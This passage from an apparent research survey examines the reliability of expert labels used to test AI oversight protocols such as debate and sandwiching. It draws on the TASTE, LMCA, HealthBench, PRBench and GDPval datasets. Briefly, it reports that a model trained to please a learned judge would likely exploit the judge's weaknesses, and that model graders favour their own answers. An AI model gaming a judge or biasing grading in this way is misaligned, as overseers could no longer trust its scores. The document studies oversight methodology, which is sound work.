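The two-point gap had a clearer effect, raising agreement by 15 points both for proposals on the same question and for those on different questions. This is unsurprising, since a researcher who scores two proposals 4 and 2 has seen a bigger difference between them than one who scores them 3 and 2.

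Baig and colleagues tested these filters on the same verdicts that produced the final 77% agreement, so that figure may be slightly too high. It also depends somewhat on which pairs were dropped to meet the limit on appearances. They chose those pairs by a fixed rule that ignored agreement. When they dropped pairs at random instead, agreement on the remaining pairs ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%.

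### What the 77% measures

In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, and often no held-out researcher scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one held-out score for each proposal, possibly from two different people, and treated the higher score as a preference. If a lenient researcher gives proposal X a 4 and a strict one gives proposal Y a 3, this method records a preference for X, even though the strict researcher might have given X a 2 and so preferred Y.

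Baig and colleagues think this noise makes 77% a slight underestimate. Their announcement of *TASTE* also gives a direct estimate, using only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. Agreement on those is 83%, but they make up only 50 of the 92 pairs. (The 83% in the table above is a different figure that happens to be the same.)

The previous section's range for the ceiling, 77% to 87% (or 83% to 91% if agreement were 83%), depends on the experts being interchangeable, and here they are not. The researcher who supplies a label is strongly confident and has seen a large difference, while the held-out researchers can have any level of confidence, and their "preference" may be a comparison of two people's scores.

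This raises the upper bound on the ceiling from 87% to 100% but leaves the lower bound at 77%. On each pair, let u be the more popular answer's lead (its share minus the other answer's share) among researchers who might have supplied the label, and let v be the same answer's lead among possible held-out verdicts, which is negative if they favor the other answer. A label and a held-out verdict then agree with probability (1 + uv)/2, so 77% agreement means that uv averages 0.54. Since v is at most 1, u must average at least 0.54, which puts the ceiling at 77% or higher. But u could be 1 on every pair if v averaged 0.54, and the ceiling would then be 100%.

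For instance, if gold labels are right 95% of the time and held-out verdicts are right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%, of pairs. Agreement is also 77% if the two accuracies are swapped. A perfect judge would score 95% against the labels in the first case and 80% in the second. Agreement alone can't be used to tell these cases apart, but the filters were meant to produce good labels, which favours the first.

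The labels also come mostly from three of the ten researchers. R1 supplied 38 of the 92, two others supplied 27 and 14, and four supplied none. A judge could therefore do well by learning the tastes of three people. Some models seem to have tried this when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the researchers' earlier scores. One explained a prediction by describing R1 as a conservative scorer who marks down projects that rely heavily on synthetic data. The model Kimi K3 reached 66% with the rubric and such examples, compared with 59% with the rubric alone.

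### Sampling error and the model scores

In the standard test, which included the rubric but no examples, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. A judge guessing at random would average 50% on 92 independent pairs, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points. The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is about what random guessing would produce. The best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60%.

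The pairs aren't independent either. Four proposals appear ten times each, so 40 of the 92 pairs contain one of them, and misjudging one of these proposals can lower a judge's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% overall but only 40% on the 52 pairs without these proposals, which implies about 77% on the other 40.

A rough calculation shows what this overlap does to the standard error. Suppose a judge with no insight forms a random impression of each proposal and picks whichever one impressed it more. Suppose also that each of the four common proposals is either the better one in all its pairs or the worse one in all of them. (This is likely, because with a two-point gap a proposal that scored 4 or 5 can only win and one that scored 1 or 2 can only lose.)

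Now take two pairs that share a proposal, which the labels favour in both. The judge gets both pairs right if that proposal made the best impression of the three, and both wrong if it made the worst. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the results match two times in three, and their correlation is 1/3.

Each of the 40 pairs shares its common proposal with nine others, so the variance of the judge's score grows by a factor of 1 + (40 × 9 × 1/3)/92, or 2.3. The standard error rises to 7.9 points, as if the benchmark had only 40 independent pairs. Judges with no insight would now score from about 35% to 65%. The other 46 proposals appear about three times each, which probably widens the range slightly.

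The researchers' 77% is well outside that range, but Fable 5's 60% is inside it. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 has real ability. It improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the common proposals. Held-out researchers matched the labels on only about 70% of those 52 pairs, so their lead over the model shrinks from 17 points to about 8.

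Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%. That could be luck, but models can also score below chance for a systematic reason. Fable 5 chose the researcher's favourite in 69% of pairs that answered different questions, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs that answered the same question when it could see that question. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although the rubric said not to focus on that. Hiding the question improved five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. Judging proposals by their fit to the question would be reasonable in many settings, but it counts as a mistake here because the researchers were told not to focus on it. Another panel with other instructions could have produced different gold labels for the same proposals.

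An oversight experiment using these 92 pairs would have trouble detecting even large effects. In the previous section's example, debate corrected 25 of every 100 verdicts and changed 5 from right to wrong. If the labels are right 80% of the time, an experiment with 92 independent pairs would detect that gain a little more than half the time, and the overlap between these pairs would make detection even less likely.

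### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded and transcribed the discussions. Fable 5 summarised the disagreements and sorted 129 of them by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% the text had confused both researchers. Discussion can resolve problems like these, which account for about a third of the disagreements.

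Other disagreements are harder to settle by talking. In 23% of cases the researchers disagreed about empirical questions, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. One of them may well be right, but nobody will know until someone does the research. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is legitimate variation of the kind Plank describes. In 5% they disagreed about how fully a proposal had to answer its question, and the remaining cases had various other causes.

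In one transcript, R1 ranked a simple proposal first because it was a natural foundation for later work, while R1's partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different one. They agreed to disagree, but R1 softened and gave both proposals an overall score of 3, keeping the simple one only nominally ahead. The benchmark excludes ties in overall score, so discussion can remove contested pairs from a dataset without resolving the disagreement. Across the whole dataset, the number of untied comparisons fell from 328 before discussion to 285 after it.

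### Whether discussion corrects errors or spreads them

People change their scores after a conversation because they notice a mistake, but also because their partner is more senior, more stubborn or better at talking. Agreement between the partners goes up either way, so agreement between pairs that never spoke to each other is more informative. For example, suppose each researcher working alone is right about 70% of the time and their errors are independent.

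| | Solo | One partner gives in to the other | Partners correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each researcher | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement between partners | 58% | 100% | at least 68% |
| Agreement with the opposing pair | 58% | 58% | 68% |

If one partner gives in, agreement with the opposing pair stays at 58%, because the opposing pair never heard the discussion. The rise among strong-confidence verdicts in *TASTE*, from 59% to 68%, is close to the last column. Baig and colleagues also tested averaging in place of discussion. When they averaged each confident researcher's solo score with the partner's, agreement with the opposing pair was 57%, no better than without averaging. They conclude that the conversations added information missing from the solo scores. However, the averaged figure rests on only 44 comparisons. The strong-confidence verdicts after discussion are also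 a different selection from those before it, so some of the gain may come from people lowering their confidence in shaky opinions.

Researchers who study expert judgment have long tried to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in *An experimental application of the Delphi method to the use of experts* (1963). The experts answer a questionnaire separately, without meeting. A coordinator circulates their answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again, usually for several rounds. This lets them learn from an argument without knowing whether a prominent panelist made it.

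The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts talk to each other. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert makes a private estimate, the group sees and discusses everyone's estimates, and then each expert privately makes a second one. A facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

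Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA, but they leave out the last step, which is to combine the experts' revised scores. Combining the scores of all four researchers on each question would probably have given more accurate labels, since independent errors tend to cancel. But each researcher added to the label would have left one fewer to check it against, and using all four would have left none.

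In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live crowd of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. One loud person could mislead their own group but not the others, so averaging across groups could cancel some of the error.

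The Eiffel Tower has a known height, so Navajas and colleagues could check that discussion brought people closer to the truth. With research proposals, an experimenter can check only whether separate discussions reach the same conclusion, and they might do so for bad reasons. The researchers in *TASTE* all came from two connected institutions, the training programme MATS and the research centre Constellation. If people in that community tend to remind each other that a certain kind of project is out of fashion, both pairs will rate it lower after talking, and they will agree more even if the lower rating is wrong.

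If the protocol under test is debate, gold labels that came out of discussion could also make it look better than it is. An argument that persuades a researcher in conversation will probably also persuade a judge who hears it from a debater, whether or not it is a good argument.

### What the filters discard

Four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions produce 540 preferences between proposals for the same question. Only 19 passed the confidence and score-gap filters. The loss is larger for proposals on different questions, because each researcher scored dozens of proposals, which could be paired in well over a thousand ways. Baig and colleagues also collected scores for 24 more questions, using a different method of generating proposals and only four of the researchers. They left these out of the benchmark because agreement was much lower, which they took as a sign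 of poorer data.

These choices make sense if the aim is reliable labels, but they mean that a good score on the benchmark shows ability on pairs where an expert saw a large difference and felt sure. Research managers often have to choose between two proposals that both look fairly good, and the benchmark excludes most such pairs.

Suppose that in a large pool of pairs, one proposal in each pair really is better, and experts see a clear difference in a fifth of the pairs. Suppose also that debate raises a judge's accuracy by 20 points on the clear pairs, where there is a strong case to make, and lowers it by 5 points on the rest, where the judge goes along with the more fluent debater. The effect over the whole pool is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0 points, but an experiment that uses only the clear pairs would report a gain of 20 points. Labels for the other pairs would be noisy, and detecting a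 5-point loss with them would take many items. Still, an experimenter who drops those pairs can't claim that the gain extends to them. The alternative is to keep them and report their scores separately, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.

Some pairs in the filtered set are still contested. The held-out researchers had a majority preference on 79 of the 92 pairs, and it went against the gold label on 16 of those 79. Using the majority's choice as the label on those 16 would lower Fable 5's score on the 79 pairs from about 62% to about 60%. The score of a judge with preferences closer to R1's could fall much more.

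### Pairs of researchers, and ten minutes per proposal

Some readers of the announcement objected to its claim that models perform worse than human researchers. The researchers had talked to a partner before settling on their scores, while each model worked alone. One reader pointed out that human agreement had beaten chance only after this discussion.

One of the benchmark's creators accepted both points and added that, even after discussion, agreement had beaten chance only when researchers reported strong confidence. The creator suggested it would be fairer to say that models perform worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but defended the test itself, arguing that a capable reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking time than from a prompt that makes it imitate a conversation, so the right way to give models more help is to raise their reasoning effort. The reader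 answered that people would remember the unqualified conclusion, and wondered whether debate between several models might be the main thing missing.

The reader's objection is partly right. The held-out researchers who scored 77% had also discussed the proposals with their own partners, so the figure doesn't represent a person working alone. The 53% from the solo stage isn't directly comparable with the models' scores either, because it includes close calls, while the models saw only the filtered pairs. A fair comparison would use the held-out researchers' scores from before the discussion, on the same 92 pairs.

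Another reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The estimate matches the schedule of six minutes for reading and scoring and four for discussion. The same reader also thought the models were underpowered because they used few tokens and could not search the web.

Baig and colleagues have their own evidence that short reviews miss things. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues say that proposals like these pass for human work partly because the models are capable and partly because reviewers have limited time.

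Misreadings and unfamiliarity with earlier work account for about a quarter of the disagreements. More time would probably prevent many of the misreadings and let researchers look up earlier work. But if each researcher spent an hour on a proposal instead of ten minutes, the same 90 hours would cover only 22 proposals with four researchers each, instead of 135.

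## Rating arguments and rubric items instead of final answers

Baig and colleagues raised agreement by discarding the verdicts that experts were unsure about. Experimenters can also keep the hard topics and ask experts a narrower question. Philosophers disagree about whether people have free will, but those on opposite sides can often agree that a particular argument about it contains a mistake. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), on this observation.

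LMCA covers "conceptual questions", which have no accessible answer and no accepted method for finding one, although people can make progress on them by weighing arguments. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it, and experts rate the critique without having to decide whether the position is true.

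Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory and Bob objects that it struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. The objection is sensible if Alice has not addressed infinite cases, but nearly irrelevant if she has explicitly restricted the theory to finite ones. People can agree on how relevant the objection is without agreeing about utilitarianism.

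### One argument and two critiques

One position in LMCA is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her even if the belief is absurd. Another critique concerns the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. This premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

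Experts rate critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. These are the ratings from Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater:

| Dimension | What it measures | "Ought" in the first premise | "Ought" in the second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
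| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

Two other raters scored the first critique 0 and 0.05 overall and the second 0.95 and 1. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

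Cooper and colleagues combine these differences into a loss, a weighted sum that is 0 when the ratings are identical. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, the product of strength and centrality 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and the other two dimensions 0.05 each. Opus 4 differs from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1, or 0.73. The two human raters have losses of 0.02 and 0.045. If the human rater gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall score count, because the other ratings of an unclear critique mean little.

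### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

Raters often cannot tell whether a critique is a weak attack on something important or a strong attack on something unimportant. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an essential criterion, but the criterion is actually trivial. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, and strong but peripheral if its target is the claim that approval voting meets this particular one. In both cases, it does the same small amount of damage to the case for approval voting.

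The same thing happened with a real LMCA critique, the claim that approval voting forces people to think strategically. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. Another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The ratings differ considerably on both dimensions, but their products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

A product of 0.25 means that a reader who was fully convinced of the position should lose a quarter of their confidence in it after reading the critique.

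### The rating test

To find out how much the ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues had several people rate the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, one rated the first 43, and another rated the first 23. They rated without seeing each other's ratings, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing and revising them. They were told to change a rating because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed. If four to six people attended throughout, the meetings alone took between half an hour and an hour of expert time per critique.

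Before the meetings, Cooper also rechecked most of her own ratings, with AI judges' verdicts available for comparison. She found that rereading helped much more than the AI verdicts. Her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and her rechecked ratings by 0.077.

Cooper and colleagues use that final average as a stand-in for the truth. A judge who reproduced it exactly would have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against the rechecked ones, which are the minimum losses given earlier. These differ slightly from her own figures because the loss is not symmetric. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a loss of 0.206 against the first ratings. Rechecking lowered the minimum by more than a third without a second expert. The true minimum may be somewhat higher, since Cooper's own final ratings count towards the average and the raters had spent hours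 influencing one another.

The discussions narrowed most large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three stayed large. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was over a critique of the claim that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. The critique was that it is odd to call a person unfree if their government removes their legs at birth, but not if they are born without legs. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.

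The third position is that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live, and its ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices, so the raters disagreed about whether the position already accounted for this objection.

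Raters who held opposite views about one critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was. The method depends on this kind of agreement, but this is a single case. Across the dataset, Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement than differences in philosophical belief. For instance, some AI-written critiques make a correct point and then give an example that shows no understanding of it, and raters disagreed about how much credit the point deserved.

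### Checking labels against AI judges

Outside the rating test, Cooper rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges. This finds mistakes with little effort, but it misses the ones she and the models share.

Suppose an expert gives 100 yes-or-no labels and gets 20 wrong. A model also gets 20 wrong, including 8 that the expert got wrong. The expert rechecks the 24 items where the two disagree and corrects the 12 wrong labels among them. The labels are now 92% right, but the model agrees with the label on all 8 remaining errors. Against these labels, the model scores 88% although it is right 80% of the time. A perfect judge scores 92%, and an oversight protocol that corrected the model on the 8 shared errors would lose points.

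Cooper and colleagues keep the original ratings alongside the revised ones, so an experimenter can score a judge against both. If a protocol improves the judge's score only against the ratings that people revised with access to AI verdicts, the experimenter should be suspicious.

### The larger release and its ceiling

The LMCA paper describes an early release with 951 rated critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. The headline score also changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

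Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible judge would score about 85, a correlation of 0.85. This implies that the labels' reliability is about 0.72, because the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. A judge with a measured correlation of 0.70 would have a correlation of 0.70/0.85, or 0.82, after correcting for the experts' inconsistency. The loss of 0.126 and the ceiling of 0.85 describe different scores on different versions of the dataset, so neither converts directly into the other.

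LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from decision theory questions and ACCoRD, a test of logical consistency. In August 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the ceiling on LMCA about a year later, after which the dataset will no longer distinguish between strong judges.

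The ceiling accounts for the raters' inconsistency but not for any consistent bias. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and more than half of the critiques have only one rating, since there are only 2,140 ratings in total. If Cooper were consistently too harsh on appeals to intuition, a judge with the same bias would score better than a fairer one.

Additional raters from the same circle may not help much. The August announcement lists all four people who rated the whole test set as researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one of them publishes on decision theory, a main topic of LMCA. People who have read the same philosophers and argued with each other for years tend to share a sense of what makes an argument good. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about conclusions. Testing this by having philosophers from a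 different tradition rate the 52 test critiques would take fairly little effort.

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could also score well on LMCA by recognising the style of a critique, without following the argument. The AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to teach these ratings to an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, using a few hundred critiques at a time and holding others out for testing. The error measure was how often the model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with each mistake weighted by the gap between the expert's ratings. The model improved on all five data splits and closed about half of the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, standard training cut the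 error from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training cut it to 0.053.

Most of the gain came from rating bad critiques more accurately. In one test set, the expert rated 58 AI-written critiques 0.1 or lower. The model rated 29% of these 0.9 or higher before training and none of them that high afterwards. The improvement held on reworded critiques, so the model had not just memorised phrasing.

However, the same expert, Cooper, rated both the training and test critiques. The model may have learned to recognise good arguments, to predict Cooper's ratings, or both, and rewording cannot show which. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also warns that a model trained to please such a judge would probably find ways to exploit its weaknesses.

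### Rubrics written by professionals

Cooper and colleagues apply one rubric to every critique. In medicine, law and finance, experimenters more often have professionals write separate criteria for each task, which puts the expert's judgment into a checklist that somebody else can apply. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians, and it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026).

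An AI model usually decides which criteria an answer meets. To check this step, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgments on whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed them in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. If every case had two physicians (94% did), Cohen's kappa would be (0.775 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.36. For comparison, the safety researchers who compared proposals for the *TASTE* benchmark, working alone, agreed 53% of the time, a kappa of 0.06.

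HealthBench scores graders with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". This keeps a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. A grader who marked everything as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

GPT-4.1, the standard HealthBench grader, scored 0.71 against the physicians' labels, and the average physician scored 0.65. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got nearly the same score for GPT-4.1. But results depend on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that three strong models gave different results with the same rubrics.

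Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score reflects physician disagreement more than any weakness of the model. The data are insufficient to test this. By the bound from the section on agreement, 77.5% agreement is compatible with an accuracy ceiling from about 78% to 87%, and two physicians per case are too few to narrow the range.

They also found that differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Missing context mattered more, with physicians disagreeing on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded and on about 13% of the others, whether or not the medical question itself was uncertain. Cooper and colleagues similarly found that raters mostly disagree about what a text means. These results suggest that experimenters can improve labels by writing fuller questions, though the effect is limited because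 missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark with rubrics for law and finance, reports better agreement. Two experts who graded the same answers to 101 tasks had a kappa of 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had kappas of 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.54. Professionals can evidently write criteria that others apply consistently, at least in some fields.

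### What agreement on rubric items leaves out

These agreement figures measure only whether raters agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether the criteria are the right ones or the points are fair. Suppose one physician writes a rubric that gives 7 points for naming the likely cause of a symptom and 3 for asking which medicines the patient takes. An answer that only names the cause scores 70%, and one that only asks about medicines scores 30%. A second physician who would give 4 and 6 points instead would rank the answers the other way round, even if both agree on which criteria each answer meets.

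The HealthBench check also covers only 34 consensus criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied 41,180 criteria to Google's AI answers, and about 85% of them were specific to one conversation.

Splitting a verdict into items reduces the effect of random mistakes. Suppose one answer meets 9 of 12 equally weighted criteria and another meets 6, and a grader makes a mistake on 20% of the items. The grader will credit the first answer with 7.8 items on average and the second with 6, and will rank them correctly about 81% of the time. With 24 criteria and the same proportions, this rises to about 90%. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the answers differ by that much.

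The second assumption may fail when strong models produce answers of similar quality. In Forum AI's *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge to assess the sources that chatbots cite in answers about the news. Its ranking of individual sources had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' ranking. When they averaged the source scores within each answer, the correlation across answers fell to 0.37. Averages differ less than individual sources do, which probably makes the answers harder to rank. An oversight experiment that scores whole answers should report agreement on whole answers, because agreement on items can be much higher.

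To make their gold labels, Goldfarb and colleagues had senior experts evaluate AI answers and explain their reasoning, and a small internal team turned this into written standards. Two other experts then labelled each item independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If experts kept disagreeing, the team revised the standard. When the team decided that reasonable people differ on a question, it put the question to a larger group and took a majority vote if necessary.

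On new items, the two experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 when they sorted sources into six types and 0.72 when they judged whether an answer was neutral. For the direction of political bias, alpha was 0.65, just below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set. The AI judge's F1 against the final labels was 0.81 for source type, 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political bias.

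Revising a standard until experts agree can make it clearer, but it can also replace the original question with an easier one. Under these standards, if a user asks a chatbot to argue for one side, doing so counts as neutral and refusing does not. Two experts who follow that rule will agree even if they have different ideas of what neutrality requires. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definitions are the best ones, and they leave open whether a different panel would have produced materially different labels.

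Evidence that rubrics improve AI judges calls for similar caution. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving a model the rubric raised the correlation between its grades and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.63. The experts were using the rubric too, so the result shows that the model could apply their criteria, but not that those criteria identify better financial work.

### Comparing whole pieces of work

Professionals can instead compare finished work directly. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional and the rest by AI models. Each comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980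 per model, although experts could save time by ranking several models' work at once.

Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if they never called a tie and 56% if they chose win, tie and loss equally often. Corrected for chance, expert agreement was roughly 0.34 to 0.42, about the same as the physicians' 0.36 on single HealthBench criteria. The fields and tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but narrower questions don't guarantee much higher agreement.

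An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and less often when it graded work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues mention evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. In an oversight experiment, this bias would be a reason not to use the same family of models both to supply the labels and to argue in the debate.

Direct comparison lets experts weigh everything that matters to them, including things nobody thought to put in a rubric. But when two experts disagree, it doesn't show the experimenter why, whereas a rubric can show whether they disagreed about a fact, what the answer meant or how much an item should count.

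### From good arguments to right conclusions

If debate moves a judge's ratings of LMCA critiques closer to Cooper's, an experimenter can conclude that debate helps the judge assess single arguments as these experts do. Oversight usually requires a decision about the conclusion, such as whether an AI system is safe to release, and getting from ratings of single arguments to that decision takes several more steps.

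The LMCA labels don't determine how much several critiques together should lower a reader's confidence in a position. Suppose two critiques each have a strength-centrality product of 0.5, and a reader starts out completely convinced of the position. The first critique should cut the reader's confidence to 0.5. The second should cut it to 0.25 if it is an independent objection, but leave it at 0.5 if it is the same objection in other words. The labels are identical in both cases. Real readers also don't start out completely convinced, and no LMCA label covers how plausible the position was to begin with.

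Another difficulty is making sure the important arguments come up. A debater might offer five arguments that all deserve high ratings and leave out the fact that defeats them. A judge who rated all five exactly as the experts would could still reach the wrong conclusion.

Some of the rules that make ratings consistent also make them a worse guide to what a person should believe. Under the LMCA rubric, an appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength, so a critique that says only "most philosophers reject this view" scores zero. That rule is reasonable for testing whether a model can reason, but for someone who has to decide about a subject they don't understand, the opinion of most specialists may be better evidence than any argument they could assess themselves.

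Cooper and colleagues support the step from arguments to conclusions by observing that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments. This doesn't show how often weighing arguments leads people to the truth. Testing that requires questions with known answers. Experts could rate arguments on both sides without knowing the answer, and the experimenter could then check how often the side with the better-rated arguments was right. A high success rate on medical or historical questions would be encouraging, but nobody could repeat the check on the philosophical questions LMCA was designed for.

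## Sandwiching with domain specialists

Sandwiching uses tasks on which specialists do better than the AI model and the model does better than the judge. The judge supervises the model without help from the specialists, who mark the result at the end. This is possible for questions about contract law or drug doses, because somebody knows the answer even if the judge doesn't, but not for most philosophical questions, whose answers nobody can mark.

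Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her starting example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to answer questions about symptoms as a random internet user might. She asked how people who knew less about medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice and verify that they had.

Cotra suggested an experiment on translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages first train a model with their feedback, and that model sets the standard. Then people who know only one of the languages try to train an equally good model using the oversight protocol being tested. If they succeed, the protocol has made up for their not knowing the other language. She suggested similar experiments with people who cannot code and people who know little economics or physics.

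The specialists must stay out of the middle stage, because a protocol that relies on their hints would stop working on a model that no specialist can check. When a reader insisted that no expert data should enter the training process, Cotra agreed and said the essay should have stressed this more. Bowman and colleagues extend the ban to anything the experts have already written, so a group testing medical advice may not consult medical textbooks.

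Specialist knowledge can also leak into the experiment through the experimenter. If someone tries ten useless protocols, scores each against the specialists' labels and reports the best, luck alone will typically make that protocol look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. Bowman and colleagues therefore aim for a protocol that works on the first attempt, with no feedback from the specialists along the way.

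Another reader doubted that experiments could solve the problem at all. Sandwiching already happens when a business owner who knows what they want from a contract but doesn't know the law works with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. People have worked this way for centuries, and the reader thought an owner who also knew the law would still usually get a much better contract.

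### The 2022 experiment and its answer keys

Bowman and colleagues intended their 2022 experiment with a chat assistant as a simplified trial of this design. They took exam questions from the MMLU dataset and timed reading questions from QuALITY, whose stories are roughly 5,000 words long. Both datasets had answer keys, so no specialist took part. They call this simplification "labels in place of experts".

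For each dataset, five people answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and then another 100 without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
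| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individual participants using the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and the expert estimate on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. But the expert figures are weak. The MMLU figure is the dataset creators' guess at what a committee of experts would score. The QuALITY figure comes from people who read the story without a time limit. They were the same sort of people as the participants, but had another 20 minutes.

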